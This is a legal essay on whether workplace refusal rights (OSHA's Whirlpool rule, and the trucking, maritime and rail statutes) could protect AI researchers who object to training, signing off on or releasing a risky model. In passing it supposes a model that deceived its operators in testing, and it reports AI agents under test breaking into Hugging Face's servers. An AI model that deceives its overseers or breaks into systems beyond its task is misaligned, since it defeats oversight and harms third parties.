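# The right to refuse dangerous work and its extension to AI researchers

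## What a right to refuse work is, and the question for AI researchers

A right to refuse work, or refusal right, legally protects an employee from being fired or otherwise punished for declining an assigned task. Legislatures and courts have granted such rights piecemeal. For example, US safety law lets a worker refuse a task that threatens imminent death or serious injury, and other statutes let medical staff decline to take part in abortions. A worker whose reason for refusing falls outside these rules usually has no protection.

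Many of the people who build artificial intelligence think it is dangerous, so whether any of these rights to refuse work could cover them has become a practical question. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Some staff at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind have asked for a right to refuse work.

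### A researcher and three tasks

Suppose a researcher in California works for a frontier developer, the term in SB 53, the state's AI safety law, for a company that trains the models requiring the most computing power. In tests, the company's newest model has deceived its operators, and nobody at the company can yet explain why. Over the following months, a manager tells the researcher to start the model's next training run, then to sign the report on its safety evaluation, and then to release the model. The report gives the test results accurately, but the researcher disputes its conclusion that the model is safe enough to release. No law clearly forbids any of the three tasks.

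Some of these tasks are easier to object to than others. An objection about danger is strongest for release, which exposes the public to the model. A training run happens inside the company, and any harm from it depends on later decisions or on the model getting out. Signing the report harms nobody directly, but it puts the researcher's name to a judgement they do not hold.

The legal gap in this case is realistic. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a company whose internal tests show that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks if coaxed past its safeguards. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and it misstates the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold thought it "highly uncertain" whether even this was illegal, although a prosecutor might win a conviction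 after a disaster. They wrote before SB 53 became law. But their company had lied to the public, and the researcher's employer has not, so a prosecutor would have fewer grounds for charges.

### At-will employment

Under *Section 2922* of the California Labor Code (2024), either side may end a job that has no fixed term, an arrangement called at-will employment. The employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. FindLaw's *Preserving the At-Will Relationship* describes this as long-standing law in California and most other states. The company can therefore dismiss the researcher for declining to start the training run, unless another law forbids it.

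Laws often limit an employer's power to dismiss at-will employees. The employers' association CalChamber warns its members in *May I fire someone based on at-will status?* that at-will status alone will not protect them against most wrongful-termination suits, or against charges of discrimination or retaliation. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, suspension or other punishment for an act that the law protects. To win a retaliation claim, a researcher therefore has to show that a law protects the act of refusing. It is not enough to show that the dismissal was unfair, or even that the objection was right.

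Even a protected worker may have trouble proving why the employer acted. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives a recent example. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the charge. Sayidali and her co-authors argue for stronger whistleblower law and read the case in that light, but their point about proof holds whichever account is true, because an outsider can hardly tell which one is.

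### Obey, disclose, refuse or resign

The researcher could obey and start the run, refuse the task while staying in the job, or resign. The researcher could also disclose the danger to a manager, a regulator, a legislator or the public. People combine these options, and the law then treats each act separately.

Suppose the researcher writes to a state regulator on Monday about the model's deceptions, and on Tuesday declines to start the training run. Whistleblower laws mostly protect disclosure, so they may cover the letter. But if the company dismisses the researcher and can show that it did so because of the refusal, having sent the letter does not protect the researcher. Likewise, a law that lets a worker stop a task does not also allow that worker to give the company's test results to a journalist. Obeying satisfies the employer, but an employee who carries out an unlawful order may be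 held responsible for it. An at-will employee can resign without special protection, but loses the job that a right to refuse would preserve.

Disclosure is easier for a legislature to protect than refusal. Bullock and Arnold call whistleblower protections "minimally burdensome" because the company can still finish and sell its model, and only has to refrain from punishing the whistleblower. This argument does not apply to refusal. An employer that has to keep a researcher who will not start training runs must find someone else to start them, and if enough staff refuse, the run will be delayed. Companies would therefore probably resist a right to refuse more strongly.

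Disclosing a danger does not always stop the work, however. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who cited The New York Times. If the account is accurate, the testing continued after the two employees reported the problem to people with the power to fix it.

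The best-known dismissals of AI safety staff are also disclosure cases. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information, while the three accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The dispute was about what the researchers had communicated and to whom, not about refusing a task.

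### Danger, unlawfulness and conscience

A worker may refuse a task because it is dangerous, unlawful, or against the worker's conscience. A single task can raise more than one of these objections. A driver told to take out a truck with failed brakes can object that the trip is both dangerous and illegal. A pacifist engineer told to design a missile may be able to object only on grounds of conscience, since the work is legal and does not endanger the engineer.

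Each objection needs a different kind of proof. An objection that work is dangerous requires somebody to judge how bad the harm would be, how likely, how soon, and who would suffer it. An objection that a task is unlawful requires a rule that the task would break. An objection of conscience depends on what the worker sincerely believes, and an employer does not refute it by showing that most people disagree with the belief.

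AI researchers who object to their work mostly want to appeal to danger or conscience, because no law forbids much of what worries them. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the point about the law in June 2024. Ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, wrote Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, whereas "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". They asked AI companies for four commitments:

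- to drop agreements that bar criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits;
- to set up an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- to let staff raise concerns openly, with protection for trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

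All four concern speech, so a company could accept them and still dismiss the researcher for declining to start the training run. The list of signers does give some indication of how safe AI employees felt, though. Five of the thirteen still worked at one of the two companies, and four of those five withheld their names.

In an ordinary safety dispute, the employer denies the danger that the worker alleges, such as a scaffold about to fall. In AI, the employer's own staff may openly share the worker's worry. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Nolan reported that Marks was speaking in a personal capacity and explained that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. So the employer in the running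 example might grant that advanced AI could be catastrophic but deny that this training run or release makes a catastrophe more likely. The researcher would have to show that the particular task is dangerous, which is much harder than showing that the field as a whole is risky.

A right to refuse on grounds of conscience would spare the researcher most of that forecasting. But here too the employer can fairly reply that training, evaluating and releasing models may be most of what it hired the researcher to do, and that a person who objects to all three has arguably stopped wanting the job. That reply is weaker against a researcher who would gladly keep studying why the model deceives people and objects only to releasing it in the meantime.

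### What refusing or leaving costs

Without a right to refuse, a researcher who declines the task can be dismissed, and a dismissed researcher loses much the same things as one who resigns. The salary stops, and a foreign researcher whose visa depends on the employer may have to find a new sponsor quickly or leave the country. Shares or share-like interests, known as equity, also make up a large part of pay at these companies. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, after a set period of service, and a researcher who leaves earlier normally loses the unvested part.

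Equity can make up much of a person's wealth even after it vests. One former OpenAI researcher, who left to start a company and could not yet sell his vested equity, told Fortune (2026) that it was "this huge proportion of my net worth".

Daniel Kokotajlo's case in 2024 showed that a company could also threaten to take back vested equity. Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. At the time, the company was pressing departing employees to sign very broad agreements not to criticize it, even on the basis of public facts, or lose equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo resigned and would not sign, which put about $2 million at risk, by TIME's estimate. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company had never taken away anyone's vested equity and never would, and that it was removing the clauses and releasing former employees from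 them. Kokotajlo was protecting his freedom to speak after leaving, so this was not a refusal in the sense used here. But his case shows that an objector may have to risk a large sum before knowing whether the employer will carry out a threat.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of AI training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In the post announcing his resignation, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly". Anthropic responded that it builds models "with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left after four months, two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, which must have softened the loss.

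AI employees who object strongly enough to act in public usually resign. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI before starting the company in 2021, and the senior researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Nolan describes such resignations as "not uncommon". The public record probably exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because a researcher who quietly declines a task and moves to another team doesn't make the news.

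A refusal right also probably would not have kept Coxon at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. Permission to decline one training run would not have addressed that fear. The researcher with the three tasks, by contrast, has a specific order to object to and a job worth keeping.

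## The US right to refuse imminently dangerous work: Whirlpool v. Marshall

Most private-sector workers in the United States, including AI researchers, have a narrow federal right to refuse work that could kill or seriously injure them. It comes from a regulation under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the main US law on workplace safety. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation in 1980, in a case about two maintenance workers at an appliance factory.

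### The screen over the factory floor

At Whirlpool's household appliance plant in Marion, Ohio, overhead conveyors carried parts around the building. The company had hung a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that fell. The screen covered a third of the plant, according to the Sixth Circuit's ruling in *Ray Marshall, Secretary of Labor, Appellant, v. Whirlpool Corporation* (1979). Maintenance workers spent several hours a week up there, picking up parts and replacing the paper that caught dripping grease. The U.S. Supreme Court later wrote that they could usually stand on the iron frames that held the mesh, but sometimes had to step onto the mesh itself.

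Several workers had fallen partly through the mesh, and one had fallen all the way to the floor and survived. Workers complained to their foremen, and in 1973 the company began putting in heavier wire. On June 28, 1974, a maintenance worker fell to his death through a section that still had the old mesh. The company then made some repairs and forbade maintenance workers to step on the mesh or the frames. They had to use hooks from raised platforms instead, which was more awkward.

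Two of the maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, thought the screen was still dangerous. On July 7 they told the maintenance superintendent, who disagreed but let them show their foreman the places that needed repair. Two days later, unhappy with the response, they asked the plant's safety director how to reach the local office of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act. He gave them a name and number and told them they "had better stop and think about what [they] were doing". Deemer called OSHA the same day.

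On the night of July 10, the foreman walked on some of the frames himself, then ordered the two men to do their usual work on a section of the old screen. The order apparently broke the company's new rule. Deemer and Cornwell refused. The company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

A little over a month later, the Secretary of Labor sued Whirlpool, asking the court to remove the reprimands and make the company pay the men for the six hours. The trial judge agreed with the Secretary that the danger was real, that the men had acted in good faith, and that they had no realistic alternative to refusing. But the judge ruled against the Secretary because the judge thought the regulation protecting the refusal was invalid.

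### From "any right" to a right to refuse

The Act does not mention refusing work. Section 11(c) forbids an employer to dismiss or discriminate against an employee for exercising "any right afforded by" the Act, and the rights Congress spelled out mostly concern information and inspections. For example, a worker who reports an imminent danger on reasonable grounds can make OSHA inspect. An inspector who finds such a danger cannot close the site, but must warn the employer and the affected workers and recommend that the Secretary ask a federal court for an injunction.

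All this takes time, and the Act does not provide for a worker who is waiting. The Sixth Circuit illustrated the problem with hypothetical cases. An employer cannot lawfully fire a worker who leaves a dangerous post, drives off and comes back with an inspector, because that worker has used a right under the Act. But a worker who phones the inspector and stays away from the hazard until the inspector arrives apparently could be fired. At Marion, the company disciplined the two men at about 11 at night, when it was doubtful that any inspector was available. Ordinary enforcement was far slower. After the fatal fall, OSHA cited Whirlpool and proposed a $600 penalty. Nearly five years later, a review commission upheld the citation and gave the company another six months to fix the screen.

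The Secretary of Labor had tried to fill the gap with a regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12 (reproduced by FindLaw). In paragraph (b)(1), the Secretary conceded that the Act gives no general right to walk off the job over possible hazards, because employers normally correct the hazards workers report and OSHA can inspect when they don't. Paragraph (b)(2) makes an exception for an employee who must choose between refusing a task and risking death or serious injury. If the refusal meets certain conditions, it counts as the exercise of a right under the Act, and section 11(c) forbids the employer to retaliate.

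Courts disagreed about whether the Secretary could issue this regulation. *The Right of an Employee under OSHA to Refuse to Work* (Fluegel, 1979) described them as sharply divided, with a federal court in Michigan accepting the regulation and one in Wyoming rejecting it. In 1977 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, struck it down in a case against the Daniel Construction Company. That court thought the regulation gave workers much the same stop-work power that Congress had refused to give inspectors, and it worried that a worker who abused the power could cripple a business. In 1979 the Sixth Circuit upheld the regulation in Whirlpool's case, knowing that its decision contradicted the Fifth Circuit's.

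On February 26, 1980, the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the Sixth Circuit. Justice Potter Stewart's opinion relied on the Act's purpose of preventing deaths and injuries, and on its general duty clause, which requires every employer to provide a workplace free from recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Inspectors cannot be in every workplace at all times, so a right to refuse helps workers get the protection that the clause requires. The Court added in a footnote that Congress had clearly wanted miners to have a similar right when it revised the mine safety law in 1977. That is rather weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant in 1970, but the ruling does not depend on it.

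### What Congress had rejected

Whirlpool relied mainly on the history of the Act. Congress had considered two provisions that looked something like the regulation, and had dropped both.

A House bill sponsored by Representative Daniels of New Jersey contained a provision that opponents called "strike with pay". Workers could ask the government to test whether materials at their workplace were toxic. If the tests found a hazard, the employer would have 60 days to correct it. After that, workers could refuse to work with the substance and still receive full pay, unless their employer had warned, trained and equipped them. The House passed a rival bill without this provision, and the final Act gave workers a right to request inspections instead. Whirlpool argued that Congress had chosen inspections over a right to walk out because it feared workers would use such a right to harass their employers.

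The Court replied that the rejected provision did not concern emergencies, since nobody could have used it until the 60 days had passed. It also found that Congress had objected mostly to the pay, which the regulation does not require. The record supports this fairly well. Senator Williams, who sponsored the Senate bill, said it relied on inspections to avoid endless disputes over whether workers could walk off "with full pay". But his remark could also be read as a preference for inspections over walkouts of any kind, which would support Whirlpool's position.

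The other rejected provision would have let Labor Department officials shut down all or part of a plant in an emergency without first going to court, for up to five days in the House version and 72 hours in the Senate's. Whirlpool argued that Congress could hardly have meant to give workers a power it had denied to government experts. The Court replied that the provision's opponents in Congress had feared unchecked government power over businesses, and that some had worried unions or employers would pressure inspectors during strikes. Neither concern applies when a worker stays off a dangerous screen.

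This answer required the Court to describe the right as very limited. Workers may avoid conditions they believe gravely endanger their own safety. They cannot order the employer to correct the hazard, and they cannot clear other people out of the area. If the foreman had sent two different men onto the mesh that night, the regulation would not have let Deemer and Cornwell stop him. Workers who rely on the regulation also risk dismissal if a court later finds they acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

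These limits are a serious obstacle to basing an AI refusal right on *Whirlpool*. The Court upheld the regulation partly because it did not let workers halt the employer's business, and many worried researchers would want to halt a training run or a release.

### The five conditions

A refusal has to meet all five of these conditions:

1. The worker has a reasonable fear of death or serious injury.
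2. The worker refuses in good faith.
3. The worker has no reasonable alternative.
4. There is too little time to remove the danger through OSHA's regular enforcement.
5. Where possible, the worker has already asked the employer to correct the danger, and the employer has not done so.

OSHA's own investigators have had trouble applying the work refusal regulation. Garrahan (2016), then head of OSHA's whistleblower program, reported in a memo to its managers, *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, that about 22 percent of the cases before the program's review bodies in fiscal 2014 involved a possible mistake about the regulation.

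The condition about fear depends on whether a reasonable person in the same position would have concluded that there was a real danger of death or serious injury, so the regulation can protect a worker who turns out to be wrong. In one of Garrahan's examples, a worker refused to operate a large machine with many blind spots unless somebody helped him avoid hitting pedestrians and coworkers. OSHA dismissed his complaint for lack of a reasonable fear of death or serious injury. Garrahan criticized the investigators for never establishing whether he quit or was fired, which is separate from whether his fear was reasonable. But the machine mainly endangered the people around it, and the regulation concerns danger to the worker who refuses.

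It is less clear whether the danger must be imminent. The Supreme Court described workers who reasonably believe that they face an "imminent risk", and OSHA's public advice page, *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, tells workers that they must genuinely believe in an imminent danger. Yet according to a checklist for investigators attached to Garrahan's memo, the risk "need not be 'imminent.'" The disagreement may not matter much in practice, because the condition about time already requires a worker to show urgency.

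A worker refuses in good faith if the refusal is really out of fear of the danger. One worker in Garrahan's memo had fainted several times from the fumes of an industrial chemical, and refused to handle it until the employer ventilated the room and provided protective equipment. The employer ordered him to train a replacement, and fired him after he refused that too. Investigators dismissed his complaint as a single invalid refusal. Garrahan pointed out that the worker had refused two different things. An investigator would have to ask why he refused each, since a worker might refuse to train a replacement out of fear of the fumes or simply to keep the job.

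Investigators decide whether a worker had a reasonable alternative by asking whether he could have done a different task, or the same task more safely. Whirlpool had a safer method, using the hooks and platforms, but the foreman ordered the men to do their usual work on the old screen.

Investigators' clearest mistakes were about whether workers had time to call OSHA. Some dismissed complaints simply because the worker had not called. One employer told a laborer to drive a forklift, which he said he had never learned to do, and fired him about ten minutes after he refused. A pipefitter was welding inside a building when the power failed, and he stopped work and eventually left in the dark. In both cases, investigators held the lack of a call against the worker without finding out whether he had had time to make one. A worker who had known about the danger for a week would have a much weaker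 case.

The request for a correction can be very simple. A man who worked with lead-contaminated waste arrived one day to find protective suits made of an unfamiliar material, and reasonably believed that they did not meet OSHA's standards. He asked for one of the old suits, the employer said no, and he refused to work. His request would seem enough, but investigators dismissed his case too, because he had not gone to the authorities.

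A worker whose refusal fails the test may still win on other grounds, because section 11(c) also protects safety complaints, including complaints to a manager. Garrahan described a laborer who handled solid waste with poor protective equipment until both his hands became infected. The employer fired him for insubordination after he complained repeatedly. His refusal to work was probably not protected, but his complaints were, and the investigators had overlooked them. Garrahan therefore told staff to close a case over an invalid refusal only when the worker had done nothing else the law protects. OSHA closed 165 complaints over invalid refusals in fiscal 2014 and 138 in fiscal 2015. In each year, these made up under 4 percent of the section 11(c) complaints it closed administratively.

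### Enforcement

A worker who suffers retaliation has 30 days to complain to OSHA. Only the Secretary of Labor, not the worker, can sue the employer under section 11(c). *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm for employers, describes how OSHA handles a complaint. An investigator hears both sides and decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated. If so, the Labor Department's lawyers decide whether to take the case to court. If not, OSHA dismisses the complaint, and the worker can only ask the agency to review its decision.

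According to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act)*, OSHA cannot reinstate the worker while the case is pending. The worker must also meet a demanding test of causation by showing that the employer would not have acted but for the protected activity. A worker who wins can get back pay and damages.

The right also does not guarantee pay for the hours of the refusal. In *Whirlpool*, the Court held that the reprimands were clearly discrimination but sent the question of the six hours' pay back to the trial court. It reasoned that an employer discriminates only by treating a worker less favorably than others in a similar situation, so an employer that pays other idle workers might have to pay the one who refused as well. The decision is sometimes reported a little more definitely. *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981), in the government's *Monthly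 Labor Review*, says that employers have no obligation to pay for the time.

Few complaints end in an official finding for the worker. The most recent outcomes that OSHA has published for each statute run through fiscal 2023:

| Fiscal year | Section 11(c) complaints decided | Found to have merit | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,757 | 20 | 490 | 870 | 377 |
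| 2019 | 2,018 | 14 | 545 | 1,067 | 392 |
| 2020 | 2,137 | 20 | 624 | 1,082 | 411 |
| 2021 | 2,263 | 21 | 598 | 1,240 | 404 |
| 2022 | 2,094 | 18 | 511 | 1,157 | 408 |
| 2023 | 2,688 | 12 | 675 | 1,550 | 451 |

In 2023 OSHA found merit in fewer than one in 200 section 11(c) complaints. About a quarter ended in a settlement, which may bring the worker some money but does not establish that the law protected the refusal. OSHA does not list refusals separately from other section 11(c) complaints, so a worker who refused a task could have better or worse odds.

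For fiscal 2025, OSHA has published only combined totals for the 25 whistleblower laws it enforces. It received 14,125 complaints, about 70 percent of them under section 11(c), and opened 3,352 cases. Pending investigations had been open for an average of 151 days, down from the year before. Its whistleblower staff has shrunk from 145 in 2023 to 114. OSHA has proposed moving the other 24 laws and 38 of those staff to a new office so that it can concentrate on section 11(c). Even with faster investigations, a company would probably have finished the disputed training run or release long before OSHA reached a decision.

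### After the end of Chevron deference

For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) abolished the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. This might seem to threaten the right to refuse dangerous work, because an agency inferred that right from a statute that doesn't mention it.

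*Whirlpool* did not rely on *Chevron*, though, because the Court decided *Chevron* four years later. It cited *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a 1944 case under which an agency's view carries weight to the extent that it persuades the judge. The Court quoted *Skidmore* with approval in *Loper Bright*. McGinnis and Pillari (2026) are not certain that *Skidmore* deference survived, but explain that if it did, the agency's view is only one factor for the judge to weigh.

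Justice Stewart, however, deferred to the Secretary more than this version of *Skidmore* would allow. He asked whether the regulation was a "permissible gloss" on the Act, and he would have upheld any "reasoned and supportable interpretation". The Court rejected that approach in *Loper Bright*, writing that if an interpretation "is not the best, it is not permissible."

A Fifth Circuit decision of July 2026 suggests how a new regulation like this one might fare. OSHA had required employers to record work-related mental illnesses, under a provision of the Act that refers to "illnesses". The court granted that OSHA's reading "may be plausible", as the law firm Pillsbury reports, but held that the best reading covers only physical illness. OSHA had also appealed to the Act's legislative history and its general purpose of making work safe. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Fifth Circuit Vacates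 OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* (2026), the court did not think these could expand the specific power Congress had granted. The argument in *Whirlpool* relied heavily on the Act's general purpose. In September the Secretary of Labor asked the court to reconsider striking down the whole rule, but did not contest the court's reading of the statute.

The Sixth Circuit, which once upheld the refusal regulation, has also become less deferential. Foley & Lardner's *Loper Bright's Evolving Application In Labor Case Appeals* describes a harassment case in which that court declined to follow a long-standing federal employment regulation. Like the refusal regulation, that regulation was interpretive, and the court concluded that it was therefore not binding.

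But the Supreme Court upheld the refusal regulation in *Whirlpool*, and lower courts must follow that decision unless the Court overrules it. In *Loper Bright*, the Court said that its earlier rulings upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain binding. It would be strange to give less protection to a ruling that never used *Chevron*. Still, Nash (2025) finds "serious questions" behind the Court's assurance. In *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, Mulvey (a lead counsel in *Loper Bright*) and Pepson (2026) list the strength of such precedents among the unresolved issues.

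The existing right is therefore probably safe for now, but OSHA would have a hard time extending it. If the agency reinterpreted section 11(c) to cover engineers who refuse to endanger the public, no precedent would protect the new rule, and a court would ask whether it was the best reading of a law about safe workplaces. A broader right would almost certainly have to come from Congress or a state legislature.

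### The researcher's three tasks

The researcher who objects to the training run, the safety report and the release works for a private company, so section 11(c) applies. California also has its own safety agency and a statute on refusing unsafe work, so the researcher could also consider a state claim. Good faith should be easy to show, since the researcher sincerely believes the model is dangerous. The researcher can also ask the manager for a correction, such as delaying the run until somebody can explain why the model deceives its operators.

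The refusal does not meet the requirement of a reasonable fear of death or serious injury. The regulation covers "a hazardous condition at the workplace" that threatens the person who refuses, and neither starting a training run from a desk nor signing the report puts the researcher in that kind of danger. Releasing the model might endanger a great many people, but it does not expose the researcher to any special risk.

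A researcher's fear of human extinction does not fit the regulation, even though a catastrophe would kill AI researchers along with everyone else, because the danger would not come from the conditions of the job and refusing would not get the researcher away from it. Deemer and Cornwell were safer as soon as they stayed off the mesh. If a researcher refuses to release the model and a colleague releases it instead, the researcher is in the same danger as before. Refusing helps only if it stops or delays the release, and the Court said that the regulation gives workers no such power over their employer.

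The condition about time is also a problem. The manager gives the three orders over several months, and the researcher knows about the deceptions before the first order, so there is plenty of time to call OSHA. But calling would do little good, because OSHA does not regulate which AI models a company may train or release, and an inspector would find nothing wrong with the office. The regulation helps workers when OSHA would arrive too late, but it makes no allowance for a danger that OSHA could never remove.

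Whether the researcher has a reasonable alternative depends on the task and on how flexible the manager is. The company might let the researcher sign the report with a written dissent, start the training run under tighter security, or release the model to a few testers first. If the manager rejects all such proposals, the researcher might well have no reasonable alternative, but would still not meet the other two conditions.

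Other parts of section 11(c) nearly cover the researcher's case. According to OSHA's desk aid, the law protects a worker who refuses to give OSHA a false statement, but the safety report gives the test results accurately and does not go to OSHA. The desk aid says the law also protects complaints about hazards to another company's employees, such as a toxicologist's objection that a chemical's label leaves out required information. So a worker may complain about a danger to another company's employees, but may not refuse work because of it. The complaint must also be about safety at work, so a letter about a deceptive AI model probably would not count.

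### A hazardous laboratory test

Now suppose the company has staff follow the model's instructions in a laboratory to test whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. At seven in the evening, the manager tells the researcher to start work that night with live cultures of a dangerous pathogen. The airflow alarm keeps sounding on the safety cabinet, the ventilated enclosure meant to keep germs away from its user. The researcher asks for a repair, another cabinet or a different task, but the manager refuses all three and insists on the work.

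This refusal could meet all five conditions. A reasonable person would fear a serious infection, the researcher has asked for a correction and for other work, and no inspector is likely to come that evening. OSHA advises workers in this position to say that they will not do the task until the employer corrects the hazard, and to stay at the workplace until the employer orders them to leave.

Small changes in the facts could defeat the claim. If the manager gave the order on Monday for work on Friday, the researcher would have had time to call OSHA. If the pathogen caused only a mild illness, the fear of death or serious injury would not be reasonable. The company might also question the researcher's good faith, especially if the researcher had spent weeks arguing against the whole evaluation before noticing the alarm. The researcher could best respond by offering to do the same work in a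 cabinet that functions properly, but a researcher who opposes the evaluation may not want to make that offer.

Even a valid refusal would only keep the researcher away from the faulty cabinet and would not stop a colleague from using it. The regulation would not cover a refusal based on fear that the pathogen would escape into the city, although some transport workers have rights to refuse work that endangers the public. Once the company repairs the cabinet, the researcher has to do the work or risk dismissal, even if the researcher's real worry was what other people might learn to make from the model.

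## Refusing in order to protect the public: drivers, seamen, rail workers and a British chef

The general US workplace safety law does not let workers refuse a task because it could hurt other people, but Congress has passed separate laws that protect such refusals in trucking, shipping, railroads and public transit. If a truck's brakes fail on a highway, people in nearby cars are in as much danger as the driver. Britain has a broader rule that also applies outside transport, and a chef relied on it after refusing to cook chicken he thought unsafe.

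### Truck drivers and seamen

OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* summarizes two grounds on which the Surface Transportation Assistance Act lets commercial drivers refuse to operate a vehicle. The first is that driving would violate a federal safety, health or security rule for commercial vehicles. The second is that the driver has a "reasonable apprehension of serious injury to himself or to the public" because of the vehicle's condition. That fear is reasonable if a reasonable person in the same circumstances would see "a real danger of accident, injury or serious impairment to health". On either ground, OSHA says, the driver must first have asked the employer to correct the problem and failed to get it corrected.

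This test is easier to meet than the one Deemer and Cornwell faced at the Whirlpool plant. The danger does not have to be imminent, and a driver who has known about bad brakes for a week does not lose protection by failing to call an inspector.

The Seaman's Protection Act has a similar test. Seamen may refuse duties because they reasonably fear that performing them would seriously injure themselves, other seamen or the public. A reasonable person would have to agree that the duties, as the employer ordered them, created a real danger of injury or serious impairment of health. The seamen must also have asked for the danger to be corrected, without success.

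The seaman's right covers more kinds of work than the driver's because it applies to "duties" in general, while the trucking law protects only a refusal to operate a vehicle. A seaman could refuse to stow leaking fuel drums next to a ferry's passengers, even though that job does not involve steering the ship.

### The driver who left his trailer

In *TransAm Trucking, Inc. v. Administrative Review Board* (2016), Tenth Circuit judges disagreed about what counts as refusing to operate a vehicle. Alphonse Maddin, a driver for TransAm, pulled over on an Illinois highway one night in January 2009. His fuel gauge was below empty, and he could not find the station where TransAm required him to buy fuel. When he tried to leave ten minutes later, the cold had locked his trailer's brakes. He reported the problem at 11:17 p.m., and TransAm arranged for a repair truck.

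The heater in the cab was not working either, and Maddin fell asleep. About two hours later his cousin telephoned and noticed that his speech was slurred. Maddin realized that his torso was numb and he could not feel his feet. He told the company's dispatcher, who advised him to "hang in there".

Half an hour later, Maddin unhitched the trailer and told his supervisor he was going to get help. The supervisor told him either to drag the trailer with its brakes locked or to stay with it until the repair truck came. Maddin drove off without the trailer. The repair truck arrived less than fifteen minutes later, and he came back to meet it. Within a week, TransAm fired him for abandoning his load.

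OSHA dismissed Maddin's complaint, but an administrative law judge in the Labor Department ruled in his favor, and the department's review board agreed. TransAm took the case to the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, arguing that Maddin had not refused to operate his vehicle because he had driven away. The company did not dispute that he had reasonably feared serious injury whether he stayed or dragged the trailer.

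Two of the three judges sided with Maddin. The Act does not define "operate", and the review board had read the word to include uses other than driving while the vehicle is under the driver's control. On that reading, TransAm's order to wait with the rig was an order to operate it, and Maddin had refused. The majority compared him to a driver who is told to keep pulling an overweight trailer but unloads part of it before finishing the trip. That driver has refused to operate the vehicle as ordered, even though he drove it. The majority thought this reading served the Act's purpose of protecting employees who disobey out of a reasonable fear for themselves or the public.

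Judge Neil Gorsuch, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, dissented. Citing a dictionary, he concluded that refusing to operate a truck means declining to make it work. TransAm had let Maddin refuse by sitting still, and fired him only after he drove the truck in a way the company had forbidden. Gorsuch wrote that an employee who may decline to use an office computer has no license to write "the great American novel" on it. He also warned against stretching a law to serve its general purpose, since Congress may have found it easier to agree on a right to sit still than on rules about when drivers may follow their own judgement.

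Gorsuch's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. But it makes the right useless to a driver who would be injured by sitting still, and TransAm had conceded that Maddin reasonably feared such an injury. The majority deferred to the board under the *Chevron* doctrine, which was still in force. It added in a footnote that it would have reached the same result without the doctrine, because a dictionary also defines "operate" as to "control the functioning of" something.

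The case shows little about how courts weigh danger to the public, because the most pressing danger that night was to Maddin himself. TransAm accused him of leaving the trailer without hazard lights or warning devices, which might have endangered other drivers. But it never claimed to have fired him for that, so the court did not have to consider whether he had protected himself at other people's expense.

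### Refusing to approve a track

The Federal Railroad Safety Act protects a kind of refusal that is closer to AI safety work. A railroad employee who inspects a track may refuse to approve it for use. The statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, forbids railroads to retaliate for refusing:

- to violate a federal law or rule on railroad safety or security, or to help somebody else violate one;
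- to work when faced with a hazardous condition related to the employee's duties;
- to "authorize the use of any safety-related equipment, track, or structures" that the employee believes are in a hazardous condition, if the employee is responsible for inspecting or repairing them.

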